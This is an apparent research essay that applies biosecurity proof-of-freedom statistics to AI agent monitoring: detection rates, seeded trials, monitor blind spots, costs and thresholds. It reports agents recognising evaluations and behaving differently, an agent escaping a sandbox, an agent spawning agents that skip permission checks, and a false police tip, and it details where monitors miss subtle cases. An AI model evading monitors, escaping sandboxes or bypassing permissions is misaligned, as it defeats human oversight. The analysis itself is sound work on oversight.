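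Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of flags at roughly 100,000 a week, of which people review about 50. Automated filters pick those 50, so the detection probability depends heavily on how well the filters identify harmful sessions. If the 50 were picked at random, a flagged harmful session would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a reviewer. Anthropic tested the filters with five planted transcripts, which is too few to show how much better than random they are.

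OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. This is a kind of repeat survey, with the employees as the second observer. GovAI objects that this comparison reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose half of all harmful sessions are obvious and half are subtle, and the monitor catches all of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. If employees notice only the obvious ones, the monitor will flag everything they flag, although it catches only 70% of harmful sessions.

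*Detection and Plant Monitoring Programs: Lessons from an Intensive Survey of Asclepias meadii with Five Observers* warns that surveys with incomplete detection can overestimate the abundance of large or flowering plants. Known AI incidents are likely to be the conspicuous ones too. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four of the incidents the company already knew about. At 95% confidence, that result supports only the claim that the scan catches more than 47% of similar cases.

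GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to a human reviewer, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because the test results mean little otherwise.

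These figures are almost exactly the inputs to surveillance calculations. Multiplying the three shares gives the detection probability of the whole system, provided that attacks are no more common in the unmonitored outputs than in the monitored ones. The time to detection is the delay in the early-detection formula.

### Whether planted cases are too easy

Planted cases often differ from real ones in ways that help the searcher. Hauser and colleagues' hawkweeds came from a greenhouse, so they were larger and healthier than wild plants. Searchers said this made them easier to identify, though probably not easier to spot. The researchers concluded the trial had probably overestimated detection. Wardlaw and colleagues had the same doubt about the paint and tape in Auckland.

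That doubt may have been misplaced in this case. Bulman and colleagues mention a later trial at three Auckland sites that used more lifelike symptoms, such as wilted leaves and small leaf spots. A single search found 51% of them, compared with about half of the painted and tagged targets. A seeded trial can therefore give a realistic answer, but a second trial was needed to show this.

Mohl and colleagues had trouble creating realistic test transcripts while developing their scanners. They gave some agents the answer to a task in advance, but many did the work honestly and some failed, so the transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agent had the answer. When the researchers told agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search the web for it, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript, but few real cases would be so obvious. The researchers left all these artificial cases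 out of their final measurements.

OpenAI's planted tests may also have been too easy. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company's latest monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen notes that OpenAI called the exercise "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways".

Human reviewers may also do better in a trial than in routine work. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, a study of searches for an invasive snake, had to use detection rates from places where the snakes were common. It cautions that searchers would probably be less effective where snakes are rare, because they are seldom rewarded with a find. Similarly, a reviewer who has cleared 500 harmless transcripts in a row may be less alert than one who knows that a tenth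 of the batch are planted test cases.

### When misses share a cause

Variation in how hard harmful sessions are to detect does not by itself invalidate the sample-size formula. Each session is a separate random draw, so only the average detection probability matters. A problem arises when the company doesn't know whether its monitor can recognise a whole kind of action.

As an earlier example showed, a 30% chance that the monitor never catches the only kind of harm present limits confidence to 70%. More generally, let u be the chance that the monitor is blind to that kind. If the monitor is blind, the search is certain to find nothing. If it is not, each examined session produces a confirmed case with probability PS, as before. Therefore

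chance of finding nothing = u + (1 − u)(1 − PS)^n

C = (1 − u) × [1 − (1 − PS)^n]

The part in square brackets can approach 1 but can't exceed it, so C can't exceed 1 − u. The table uses a 10% chance of blindness, a design prevalence of one in 100,000, and a 70% chance of detection if the monitor is not blind.

| Sessions examined | Confidence if the monitor is certainly not blind | Confidence with a 10% chance of blindness |
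|---|---|---|
| 428,000 | 95% | 85.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | Just under 90% |

After the first few hundred thousand sessions, reading more sessions achieves very little. If the harm is present at the design prevalence and a search of 428,000 sessions has found nothing, there is a 69% chance that the monitor is blind to it (the 0.1 prior probability of blindness divided by the 0.145 probability of finding nothing). After a million sessions with nothing found, that chance is about 99%.

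A 10% chance that the monitor cannot detect any of the harm is different from a certainty that it cannot detect 10% of the harm. In the second case, the average detection probability is 63%, and the company can reach 95% confidence about harmful sessions as a whole by examining about 476,000 sessions instead of 428,000, but it would still have no evidence about the 10% that the monitor cannot detect.

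A second monitor can raise the ceiling. If each of two monitors independently has a 10% chance of blindness, both are blind only 1% of the time, so the ceiling rises to 99%. If they are always blind to the same things, it stays at 90%. The Auckland observers and Mohl and colleagues' scanners both suggest that real cases often fall between these two extremes.

Planting realistic test cases can remove the ceiling for a particular kind of harm. If the monitor catches even one, it can detect that kind, and planting more cases will let us measure how often it does. The ceiling remains for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, which before July 2026 could easily have included sending the police a false tip through a web form.

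### Agents that recognise a test

A company could also measure detection by putting live agents in situations where some will misbehave and checking how many cases the monitor catches. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Misbehaviour in a test may therefore differ from misbehaviour in ordinary use.

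Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions in a test, but only half of the harmful sessions in ordinary use resemble the test sessions. If it catches none of the other half, its true detection probability is 45%, and if it catches all of them, it is 95%. Running more of the same tests would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

Transcripts written in advance avoid the problem because no agent takes part in the trial, but the people who write them have to guess what real misbehaviour would look like. Human searchers can also spoil a trial. Hauser and colleagues warn that they may notice patterns in where the targets are, or try unusually hard because they know it is a trial.

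### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For a known kind of harm, a company could run a convincing trial now. It could have outsiders write 100 cases, hide them in ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers, and track each one through to the reviewers' decision. If the reviewers confirmed 70, the 95% interval for the detection probability would run from about 61% to 79%. The search of 428,000 sessions would then give between 93% and 97% confidence, which is precise enough for most purposes. If the trial used only ten cases and the reviewers confirmed seven, that confidence could be anywhere from 78% to 98%.

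The company should also plant harmless transcripts that look suspicious, so that reviewers can't do well by escalating everything. *On the trail of a critically endangered fungus* describes a similar precaution in a trial of a detection dog and a human searcher. The researchers put specimens of the fungus in 16 plots and left five control plots without any.

The company could check whether planted cases are a fair substitute for real ones by running a monitor on harmful sessions that came to light in other ways, such as through a complaint from a website owner. The monitor would need to have been built before anyone knew about those sessions. OpenAI's 19 published cases might be enough for a rough comparison. If the monitor caught 13 of the 19, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 43% to 87%. That could show that a 95% detection rate on planted cases was too optimistic,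 but it could not distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 75%. Known incidents may also be easier to detect than unknown ones, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

Blindness to new kinds of harm needs a different test. Developers could build the monitor without examples of certain kinds of harm, then plant cases of those kinds. If a monitor were blind to 10% of all kinds, 29 kinds chosen at random would include at least one blind spot about 95% of the time. Finding no blind spots among 29 kinds would therefore support u being below 10%. GPT-5.4's errors on Tau2's conversations show that a model can fail in a setting its developers had not used, although those errors were false alarms, not missed cases.

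These trials could show that the statisticians' method works for the kinds of harm people have thought of, or that the sceptics are right to distrust it even for those. But nobody can choose at random from harms that no one has imagined yet, so the 29 kinds may not represent the next kind to appear. A company that reports 95% confidence should therefore list the kinds of harm it planted, because it has measured its detection probability only for those.

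## How long does a finding of absence stay valid?

Even after measuring its detection probability, a company can examine only sessions that have already run, and it usually wants to know about future ones. Old sessions are evidence about new ones only while the agents and their uses stay similar. How far to rely on old results is the second point on which the three views disagree. Surveillance statisticians keep using them but give them less weight as they age, at a stated rate. A company that reads every session depends on old results less because it can replace them quickly. Sceptics doubt that any number of clean sessions can show how agents will behave after a future change.

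### From surveillance confidence to probability of freedom

Let q be the probability, before a search, that harmful sessions are present at the design prevalence, and let C be the surveillance confidence. A search can find nothing for two reasons. Either the problem is absent, which has probability 1 − q, or it is present and the search misses it, which has probability q(1 − C). Together these come to 1 − qC. By Bayes' rule, the probability of freedom is the part of that total in which the problem is absent:

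probability of freedom = (1 − q) / (1 − qC)

Suppose a company starts with q = 50% and each month searches enough sessions to reach C = 60%, about 131,000 in the base example. After one clean month, the probability of freedom is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If nothing changed, each further clean month would multiply the odds of freedom by 1/(1 − C), or 2.5, raising the probability to 86% after two months and 94% after three.

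That multiplication assumes each month's search has an independent chance of finding the problem. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor cannot detect the harm at all, a probability of freedom that starts at 50% can't rise above 91%, however many clean months follow.

### Adding the chance of reintroduction

Sergeant gives the step that carries one period's result into the next. Let i be the chance that the problem arrives during a month, and let u be the chance that it was still present after the last clean search. At the start of the next month, the problem is present if the last search missed it or if it has arrived since:

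new q = u + i − ui

With i = 5%, the 29% chance left after the first month becomes 32% before the second search. The table continues the calculation.

| Month | Probability of freedom before the search | After a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 80% | 91% |
| 6 | 91% | 96% |
| 12 | 91.7% | 96.5% |

The figure then stops rising. Between searches, the chance of a new arrival lowers it from 96.5% to 91.7%, and the next clean search only restores it. More months don't help because almost all the remaining doubt concerns recent arrivals, which earlier searches had no chance to find. In general, the probability after a clean search levels off at

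(1 − i/C) / (1 − i)

The company can raise this ceiling by searching harder or by making introductions rarer. Raising the detection probability, C, to 90% lifts the ceiling to 99.4% and takes about 329,000 sessions a month. Cutting i to 1% lifts it to 99.3%. If the company has overestimated C and the true value is 30%, the ceiling is only 88%.

A company may also want its confidence that the behaviour is absent to stay above a target at all times, including just before a search. Sergeant's formula for this is C = i/(1 − target), where C is the confidence each search must provide and i is the chance of introduction between searches. With a 5% monthly chance of introduction and a 95% target, C would have to be 100%, which no monthly search can achieve. A weekly search needs only 24% confidence, or about 38,000 sessions a week.

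Reading every session works even better. At ten million sessions a month, each day's reading gives about 90% confidence at a design prevalence of one in 100,000. Once the probability of freedom levels off, it stays at or above 99.8%, provided reviewers resolve each day's flags promptly. With full coverage, the age of the evidence therefore hardly matters for problems at that prevalence.

The same arithmetic supports the sceptics when the harm is much rarer. If the harm occurs in one in a billion sessions, reading all ten million sessions gives a monthly confidence of only 0.7%. A 5% monthly chance of introduction outweighs that evidence, so the probability of freedom falls even though every search finds nothing. Rare catastrophes may warrant a much lower i than ordinary harms, but even one introduction every 12 years would cancel the evidence. The earlier example's figure of 36 years of observation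 applies only if nothing changes during that time.

### How such findings have held up

Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, applied this calculation to polio in Australia, starting from even odds that the country was free of it. About one infection in 200 causes the paralysis that doctors are meant to report, so a month of surveillance had an 8.2% chance of detecting polio at a prevalence of one in 100,000. The researchers estimated the chance of polio being introduced at about 0.28% a month. At the same prevalence, five years without a detection gave a 96.9% probability of freedom, and 15 more years raised it only to 97.8%. At a prevalence of one in a million, 20 years without a detection gave 69%. Better reporting and testing would have helped far more than longer surveillance. If Australia had met the World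 Health Organization's targets, two years would have been enough to reach 99% at the higher prevalence.

Nigeria's experience with polio lets us compare an estimated probability of absence with what happened. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, after 23 months without a detected case, health officials in June 2016 could have concluded there was an 85% probability that the country was free of wild polio. In July the virus was detected in the north-eastern state of Borno, where it had probably been circulating unnoticed. For the next period without a detected case, which ended with the official declaration of elimination in August 2020, the model gives a probability of 98%.

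Nightingale and colleagues think both results support the method. But two outcomes are a weak test, and the researchers knew both when they built the model. The model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading, if the design prevalence had been ten times higher. The usual indicators of surveillance quality also stayed above target in most districts, although conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible. A company could likewise wrongly conclude that a harm was absent if its monitor worked well on average but missed the one deployment where the harm persisted.

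A finding of absence does not rule out an infection rarer than the design prevalence. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, estimated a 99% probability that Sweden was free of a dangerous fox tapeworm at the end of 2009. Their article appeared in February 2011, the same month Sweden first detected the parasite. Tests on 2,985 foxes then put its prevalence at about 0.1%, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*. The 99% estimate was based on a design prevalence of 1% for foxes, so the parasite could have been present all along without contradicting it. When Wahlström and colleagues tried 0.05%, the probability fell to 54%.

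The tapeworm could also have arrived after 2009. The study's inputs imply about a 14% chance of introduction each year, so the 99% would have fallen to roughly 85% after a year without new tests.

### What counts as an introduction for agents

For agents, an introduction is any change that could produce harmful sessions where there were none before, most obviously a new model version. The OpenAI model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox in a situation where earlier models had given up, so their clean records would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

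New tools and permissions can make an old habit harmful. An agent that fills in every form does no damage until somebody gives it a live browser. New instructions, or old instructions in a new setting, can also cause harm. At Anthropic, old instructions in a new setting led an agent to start other agents that could skip permission checks. New kinds of customers bring new tasks, so finding no dangerous behaviour at software firms is only weak evidence of how an agent will behave at hospitals.

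Unlike a plant-health service, a company makes most of these changes itself and records their dates, so it can search hardest just after each one. But users write new prompts every day, and a configuration error can open internet access, so some chance of introduction remains even in a month with no planned changes.

Changing the monitor also matters because, although it introduces no harm, the old detection probability may no longer apply. Anthropic moved one of its monitors from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, which also suggests the pace of releases: two version numbers in about four months. If a company's agents change version every two months, the three clean months in the worked example cannot all come from the same version.

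### How much to discount after a release

The probability that a population is free of an infection can depend heavily on the chance of introduction, which is often a guess. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* reports this probability for one island's koalas after 22 years of surveillance. At a design prevalence of 1%, it was 96.5% assuming a 1% yearly chance of introduction, but only 39% assuming a 20% chance.

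*Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, European guidance on a fatal disease of deer, suggests assuming at least one introduction per 1,000 years, or at least one per 50 years where a neighbouring area is infected. Such guesses can need revising after an outbreak. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a livestock disease in Georgia and Armenia, initially tried yearly introduction chances of 1% and 5%. The disease then reappeared in Georgia in 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak.

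Watkins and colleagues started from the historical record, and a company could do the same with its releases. If s of its last n releases introduced a new harmful behaviour, their method gives an average estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability that the next release will too. One such release out of eight gives 20%.

The table compares this with other rules. The company started from even odds and has had six clean months at C = 60%, with a new version every two months. Today it releases another. The last column shows how many of the new version's sessions the company must examine and find clean to reach a 95% probability of freedom, using the base example's design prevalence and detection probability.

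| Rule for old evidence | Probability of freedom on release day | Clean sessions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore releases and keep everything | 99.6% | None |
| Assume a 5% chance of introduction every month | 91% | 86,000 |
| Halve the weight of all earlier evidence at each release | 83% | 192,000 |
| Assume a 20% chance at each release and 1% in other months | 75% | 260,000 |
| Start again from 50% at each release | 50% | 421,000 |

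Keeping all the earlier evidence at full weight is hard to defend, because it assumes that a new version can't behave worse than the old one. Discounting the evidence at a flat monthly rate is too severe in months without a release and too lenient on release day. Halving its weight at each release at least responds to releases, but no record of past introductions could be used to show that one half is the right fraction.

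Starting again is the safest rule for harms that come from the model itself, but it is wasteful for harms that come from its surroundings, such as a badly configured test environment, because a new model does not change the configuration. The fourth rule seems the best general choice because the company can revise the 20% as it learns from further releases. But the company can only count the introductions it noticed, so the estimate will tend to be too low. The discount should also be larger for a release that makes the model much more capable than for a minor update.

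### Declaring a pest eradicated

After an eradication, officials know that the pest was there, so they have to show that their treatment worked. In June 2004 inspectors found citrus canker, a bacterial disease, in an orchard near Emerald in Queensland. The disease eventually affected three orchards and was last detected in May 2005. According to the Queensland Government's *Citrus canker declared eradicated in Queensland* (2009), the authorities destroyed about 490,000 commercial citrus trees, 4,000 residential trees and 150,000 native citrus plants. They kept the area free of citrus for 18 months so that any remaining bacteria could not cause new infections.

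Growers then replanted, and inspectors checked the new trees every three months for another 18 months. IPPC's *Update on citrus canker eradication program in Emerald Queensland now eradicated* (2008) adds that surveyors checked the remaining native citrus outside the destruction zones every 90 days. Officials declared Emerald free in January 2009, 44 months after the last detection. The replanting made the finding much stronger, because it gave any surviving bacteria about 190,000 new trees to infect.

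FreshFruitPortal's *Australia declared free from citrus canker* (2021) reports that citrus canker reappeared in Australia in April 2018, on potted plants in Darwin. Darwin is in a different part of the country from Emerald, so the outbreak does not show that the Emerald declaration was wrong. It did end Australia's freedom from the disease, and a second eradication programme followed. Farm Biosecurity dates the agreement on proof of freedom to 8 April 2021.

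Queensland's other well-documented case is the cocoa pod borer, a moth whose larvae damage cocoa pods. It was detected in 2011 and declared eradicated in January 2014, according to IPPC's *Eradication of cocoa pod borer from Australia* (2014). The University of Melbourne's Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA) later used the proof-of-freedom proposals for both pests to illustrate how to choose the amount of surveillance. CEBRA's *Post-border surveillance and area freedom* notes that the international sampling standard does not explain how to set the confidence level or design prevalence. CEBRA's method sets them by weighing the cost of searching against the damage if the pest is still there.

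### Pigs, cats and survivors that avoid capture

Hunters killed 5,036 feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, California, in a $5 million programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*. Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, used the hunting records to estimate how the chance of detecting a pig depended on search effort. For example, if one round of hunting takes 60 pigs and a second round with the same effort takes 24, each round seems to catch 60% of the pigs present, which implies there were 100 at the start and 16 are left.

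The researchers then calculated how much searching without a find would justify declaring success. One criterion limited the probability that pigs remained undetected, and the other minimised expected costs. Under both, the answer depended heavily on how confident people were beforehand that the pigs were gone, unless they searched more than 30 kilometres by air, or 38 kilometres on the ground, per square kilometre.

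A similar model passed a modest test on San Nicolas Island, also in California. After a team had removed 57 feral cats, *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* (Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues, 2010) estimated a 95% chance that between one and four remained. The team found two more, then searched 270 kilometres for signs of cats and ran cameras for 3,294 camera-nights without finding another.

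These models can fail if the survivors differ from the animals already caught. Ramsey and Will (2012), in *Framework for undertaking eradication programs on insular populations of vertebrate pests*, warn that animals may avoid a particular removal method, by instinct or because they have learned to. Catches then fall to zero, as they would after a successful eradication, even though some animals remain. Managers need a second detection method running alongside the first to distinguish avoidance from eradication.

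### Declaring a harmful behaviour fixed

A company that retrains a model to remove a harmful behaviour is in much the same position. Its prior is the chance that the retraining failed. If its developers are 70% sure that the fix worked, the company needs about 300,000 clean sessions in the base example to reach a 95% probability of freedom. If they are 90% sure, it needs only 107,000, so the developers' greater optimism can replace almost two-thirds of the search. As with the pigs, a large enough search makes the prior unimportant. After 658,000 clean sessions, which give 99% confidence, the probability of freedom is at least 99% if the developers were at least 50% sure that the fix worked.

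The company also must not use the old rate of the behaviour as its design prevalence. If retraining made the behaviour ten times rarer, a search that gives 95% confidence at the old rate would have only a 26% chance of detecting it.

Retraining can also make the monitor less effective, just as trapping can leave only the animals that avoid traps. The monitor in the earlier example catches 70% of harmful sessions overall, but only 40% of the subtle ones. If the company trains the model on the flagged sessions and this removes only the obvious kind, every remaining harmful session is subtle and the detection probability falls to 40%. A clean search of 428,000 sessions then gives 82% confidence instead of 95%. The company should therefore repeat its seeded trial after retraining, and include a monitor that was not used to choose the training examples.

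Restricting an agent resembles the period without citrus trees at Emerald, except that canker bacteria die out without a host, whereas a model doesn't lose a habit just because it can't act on it. Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations after the false police tip, which prevents a repeat there, but clean sessions from the restricted period are no evidence that the behaviour has gone. To get that evidence, the company has to do something like the replanting, restoring access in stages and giving the model the same kinds of task, forms and obstacles that led to the original incident. Even then, the result applies only to that model version, and the next release could reintroduce the behaviour.

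## How much confidence does a monitoring budget buy?

The third disagreement is about how much monitoring to pay for. Surveillance statisticians recommend sampling because it costs far less than examining everything. People who want to monitor every session reply that automated review is cheap, and the sceptics think no affordable amount of monitoring could rule out the rarest catastrophes. All three claims can be tested with a simple cost model.

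### The cost of examining one session

Suppose that the monitor costs $0.02 to read a session, that a reviewer costs $20 for each flag, and that the false-positive rate is 1%. The average cost of examining a session is then

$0.02 + 0.01 × $20 = $0.22

These prices are illustrative. At $0.22 a session, the base example's 428,000 sessions cost about $94,000, and human review makes up 91% of the bill. Halving the price of reading would save less than 5%, while halving the false-positive rate would save 45%.

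More generally, let c be the cost of reading a session, r the cost of reviewing a flag, and f the false-positive rate. Multiplying the cost per session by the sample size gives

total cost ≈ [−ln(1 − C) / P] × [(c + fr) / S]

The first bracket depends only on the claim the company wants to make, and the second only on its monitor and reviewers. Reducing the design prevalence tenfold raises the cost of the search tenfold, to about $942,000. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds much less. It increases the cost about 1.5 times, to $145,000, because every additional $21,800 halves the chance that the search misses the problem.

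The $145,000 search also gives 95% confidence at a design prevalence of about one in 154,000. Both statements describe the same search, so the company can make both.

If the company examines only the wide-permission sessions from the earlier example, the cost falls to about $9,200, a tenth of the original. The company then reaches 95% confidence only if those sessions really are 20 times as risky as the others.

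Apollo Research reports that its standard monitor costs 3–5% as much as running the agent, so $0.02 would be reasonable for a session that costs $0.50 to run. A session that lasts all day would cost more to monitor. The $20 is a guess, equivalent to 15 minutes of work by someone who costs $80 an hour.

The 1% false-positive rate is close to the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors flagged in April 2026, but an automated filter then discarded most of those flags. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewers received about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions, or no more than about one session in 10,000.

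A filter of this kind can greatly reduce the cost of monitoring. Suppose it rereads each flagged session for $0.40, discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the genuine cases. The cost per session falls from $0.22 to $0.034, and the detection probability from 70% to 63%. The company needs about 475,000 sessions instead of 428,000, but pays only $16,000 instead of $94,000. The filter would save money even if it kept only one genuine case in six. However, the company would first have to measure what share of genuine cases the filter keeps.

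### Choosing the monitor's threshold

Many monitors give each session a score, and the company sets the threshold score at which a person reviews the session. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. For a claim of absence, the best threshold minimises the cost per session divided by the detection probability, which is the second bracket in the cost formula.

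The table compares four invented settings of one monitor. The detection probabilities account for human review, and the sample sizes are for 95% confidence at a design prevalence of one in 100,000.

| Threshold | Detection probability | False-positive rate | Cost per session | Cost per session divided by detection probability | Sessions needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 85% | 5% | $1.02 | $1.20 | 352,000 | $359,000 |
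| Low (base example) | 70% | 1% | $0.22 | $0.31 | 428,000 | $94,000 |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | $0.04 | $0.10 | 749,000 | $30,000 |
| Very high | 10% | 0.01% | $0.022 | $0.22 | 2,996,000 | $66,000 |

The high threshold misses more than half of the harmful sessions, yet it gives the same confidence as the base example for less than a third of the price. The company makes up for the misses by reading more sessions, which is cheap when few flags need review. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it raises the detection probability by a larger percentage than it raises the cost per session. Lowering it from the higher to the lower of the two middle settings raises the detection probability by 75% but the cost per session by 450%.

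The very high threshold is too strict. It produces almost no false alarms, but the company has to read three million sessions at $0.02 each. The best setting also depends on the price of review. If reviewing a flag cost $2 instead of $20, the two middle settings would each cost about $17,000.

A high threshold is a poor choice if the company has few sessions. Suppose it has only 500,000, of which five would be harmful at the design prevalence. With the low threshold, the company can reach 95% confidence by examining about 322,000 sessions for $71,000. With the high threshold, the monitor would miss all five harmful sessions 8% of the time even if it read every session, so the company's confidence couldn't exceed 92%.

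The calculation can also mislead when there are different kinds of harmful session. Suppose that, as in an earlier example, the low threshold catches every obvious harmful session and 40% of the equally common subtle ones, while the high threshold catches 80% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. Their averages are still 70% and 40%. To show that subtle harmful sessions are rarer than one in 100,000, the company would need 749,000 sessions at the low threshold, at a cost of $165,000. It could not show this at the high threshold, whatever it spent, because that threshold catches no subtle sessions. A company should therefore use planted cases to check that a stricter setting still catches some of every kind of harm the company wants to rule out.

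A company that wants to find and repair individual cases has a different reason to prefer the low threshold. Suppose 100 of its ten million monthly sessions are harmful. Reading every session flagged at the high threshold costs $400,000 and finds 40 of them, or $10,000 per case. The low threshold costs $2.2 million and finds 70, so each of the extra 30 cases costs $60,000. That may be worth paying to find a break-in, but it is hard to justify for an unwanted gym booking.

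Apollo Research has published thresholds for its monitor, which scores each action from 1 to 10 for how much control the user would lose by allowing it, or how much the action suggests the user has already lost. For example, reading a file of passwords for no good reason scores 5, and overwriting the history of shared code scores 7. Apollo recommends never blocking actions that score 1 to 3, and lets customers set the threshold above that. The standard version uses a threshold of 6 at both model stages. The cheaper version uses a less expensive second model and raises the first threshold to 7, so fewer actions reach that model.

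At the midpoints of Apollo's price ranges, the cheaper version costs half as much as the standard version and catches nearly as many serious failures, so its cost divided by its detection probability is about half as high. But this comparison leaves out false alarms. The standard version blocked no benign actions in Apollo's test, while Apollo says only that the cheaper version's rate was below 1%. At $20 a review, one extra false alarm per 1,000 sessions would add $0.02 per session, as much as reading the session costs, so a small difference in false alarms could cancel the whole saving.

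### When to stop looking for a weed

So far, the company has chosen a design prevalence and a confidence level first and then worked out the bill. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, work in the other direction. They object to the practice of declaring an invasive plant eradicated once the chance that it remains falls to an arbitrary 5% or 1%. Instead, they look for the number of consecutive surveys without a find that minimises

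net expected cost = cost of the surveys + (chance that the plant remains × cost of its escape)

As a simplified example, suppose there is an 8% chance that the weed remains, each clean survey halves this chance, and an escape would cost $1 million. The first survey reduces the expected loss by $40,000, the second by $20,000 and the third by $10,000. If a survey costs $15,000, the managers should do two and stop, accepting a 2% chance that the weed is still there. If surveys were cheaper or the weed more damaging, they should continue for longer.

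Regan and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb gave nearly the same answers as an exact calculation. They applied the method to bitterweed, *Helenium amarum*, and calculated that three years of surveys without a find were needed before stopping. They concluded that the eradication programme had been cautious about when to stop.

Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, repeated the exercise with the same data and got 11 years. Regan and colleagues had estimated how easily surveyors could detect the plant and how likely it was to persist, whereas Rout and McCarthy used the pattern of past sightings to calculate the chance that it remained, which gave much higher probabilities. Even with a price on mistakes, we therefore still need a good estimate of the chance that the problem is still there.

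The programme to remove feral cats from San Nicolas Island shows why a fixed confidence level can be wasteful. Ramsey and colleagues estimated that wrongly declaring success would cost $1.4 million, the price of repeating the whole programme, while a camera trap cost $1.70 a night. With no prior opinion about whether cats remained, the managers would have needed 277 camera-nights without a detection to reduce the chance of a surviving cat to 5%, and 427 to reduce it to 1%. Net expected cost was lowest at 1,196 camera-nights.

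Stopping at 277 would have saved about $1,600 on cameras but left an expected loss of $70,000 (5% of $1.4 million). Searching on foot cost $76.20 a kilometre, so there was less reason to go far beyond the 5% rule, and the best distance was 75 kilometres, compared with 45 under the rule. Ramsey and colleagues also found that searching too little raised the expected cost much faster than searching too much. They thought managers should err towards more monitoring, since survivors might be harder to find than the model assumed. A company has the same reason to continue well past 95% confidence if its monitor is cheap and a failure would be costly.

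### Dividing a budget among deployments

A plant-health service usually has many places to search, and the likeliest place for a pest may be hard to search or have little to lose. Hauser and McCarthy (2009), in *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, took account of all these differences. Their objective is to minimise the cost of searching plus the expected loss from pests that the searchers miss:

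sum over all sites of [x_i + p_i × R_i × e^(−λ_i x_i)]

Here x_i is the amount spent at site i, p_i is the chance that the pest is there, and R_i is the loss if searchers miss it. The last term is the chance of missing a pest that is present, and λ_i measures how quickly spending reduces that chance. That term is the search-time curve from the seeded trials, with money in place of time.

At the best allocation, the last dollar spent at each searched site prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so λ_i p_i R_i e^(−λ_i x_i) = 1. Solving for x_i gives

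x_i = ln(λ_i p_i R_i) / λ_i, if λ_i p_i R_i is greater than 1

and otherwise zero. Since 1/λ_i is the average cost of finding the pest if it is there, a site is worth searching only if the expected loss, p_i R_i, exceeds that cost.

In *Resource allocation for efficient environmental management*, Hauser, McCarthy and colleagues used this method to plan searches for orange hawkweed on the Bogong High Plains in Victoria. The estimated chance of finding the weed at a site ranged from almost zero to 5%, and shrubs made some sites harder to search than those with low grass. The best search times ranged from less than a minute to 20 minutes per four-hectare site. When the budget is too small for the ideal plan, surveyors can rank sites by λ_i p_i R_i and skip the lowest-ranked ones.

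For agents, the sites could be deployments, and λ is the design prevalence times the detection probability, divided by the cost per session. In the base example, 1/λ is about $31,400. Substituting the best spending into the formula for confidence gives

C = 1 − 1 / (λpR)

The company can then calculate the confidence level instead of choosing it by convention. In the base example, 95% is the right level when the expected loss is about $629,000, which is 20 times the average cost of finding the problem. For 99%, the expected loss would have to be $3.1 million. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem is present, 95% confidence makes sense when missing it would cost about $6.3 million.

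The next table applies the method to three invented deployments, at 70% detection and $0.22 a session.

| Deployment | Chance that a problem is present | Prevalence if present | Loss if missed | Score (λpR) | Best spending | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 64 | $13,100 | 98% |
| Internal coding | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | 3.2 | $36,400 | 69% |
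| Customer support | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | 0.3 | $0 | 0% |

The security tests have the highest score but don't receive the most money, because a problem there would be common enough to find quickly. Once the company has spent $13,100 on them, it prevents more loss by spending the next dollar on internal coding. If the company split the same $49,400 equally among the three, its expected loss from missed problems would rise from about $45,000 to $66,000.

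Spending nothing on customer support is the weakest part of the plan. The company might have chosen the 5% without good evidence, and if the figure is too low, the company is unlikely to find out without searching there. Hauser and colleagues note that uncertainty about the inputs favours spreading resources more widely, which is another argument for the small random sample recommended earlier for risk-based searches.

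### Paying to find problems earlier

A company that monitors continuously also has to consider what happens while a problem goes undetected. Plant-health services face the same concern when new pests keep arriving. *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* models the trade-off between the cost of surveillance and the cost of damage and control, which rises when less surveillance lets a pest spread further before anyone finds it.

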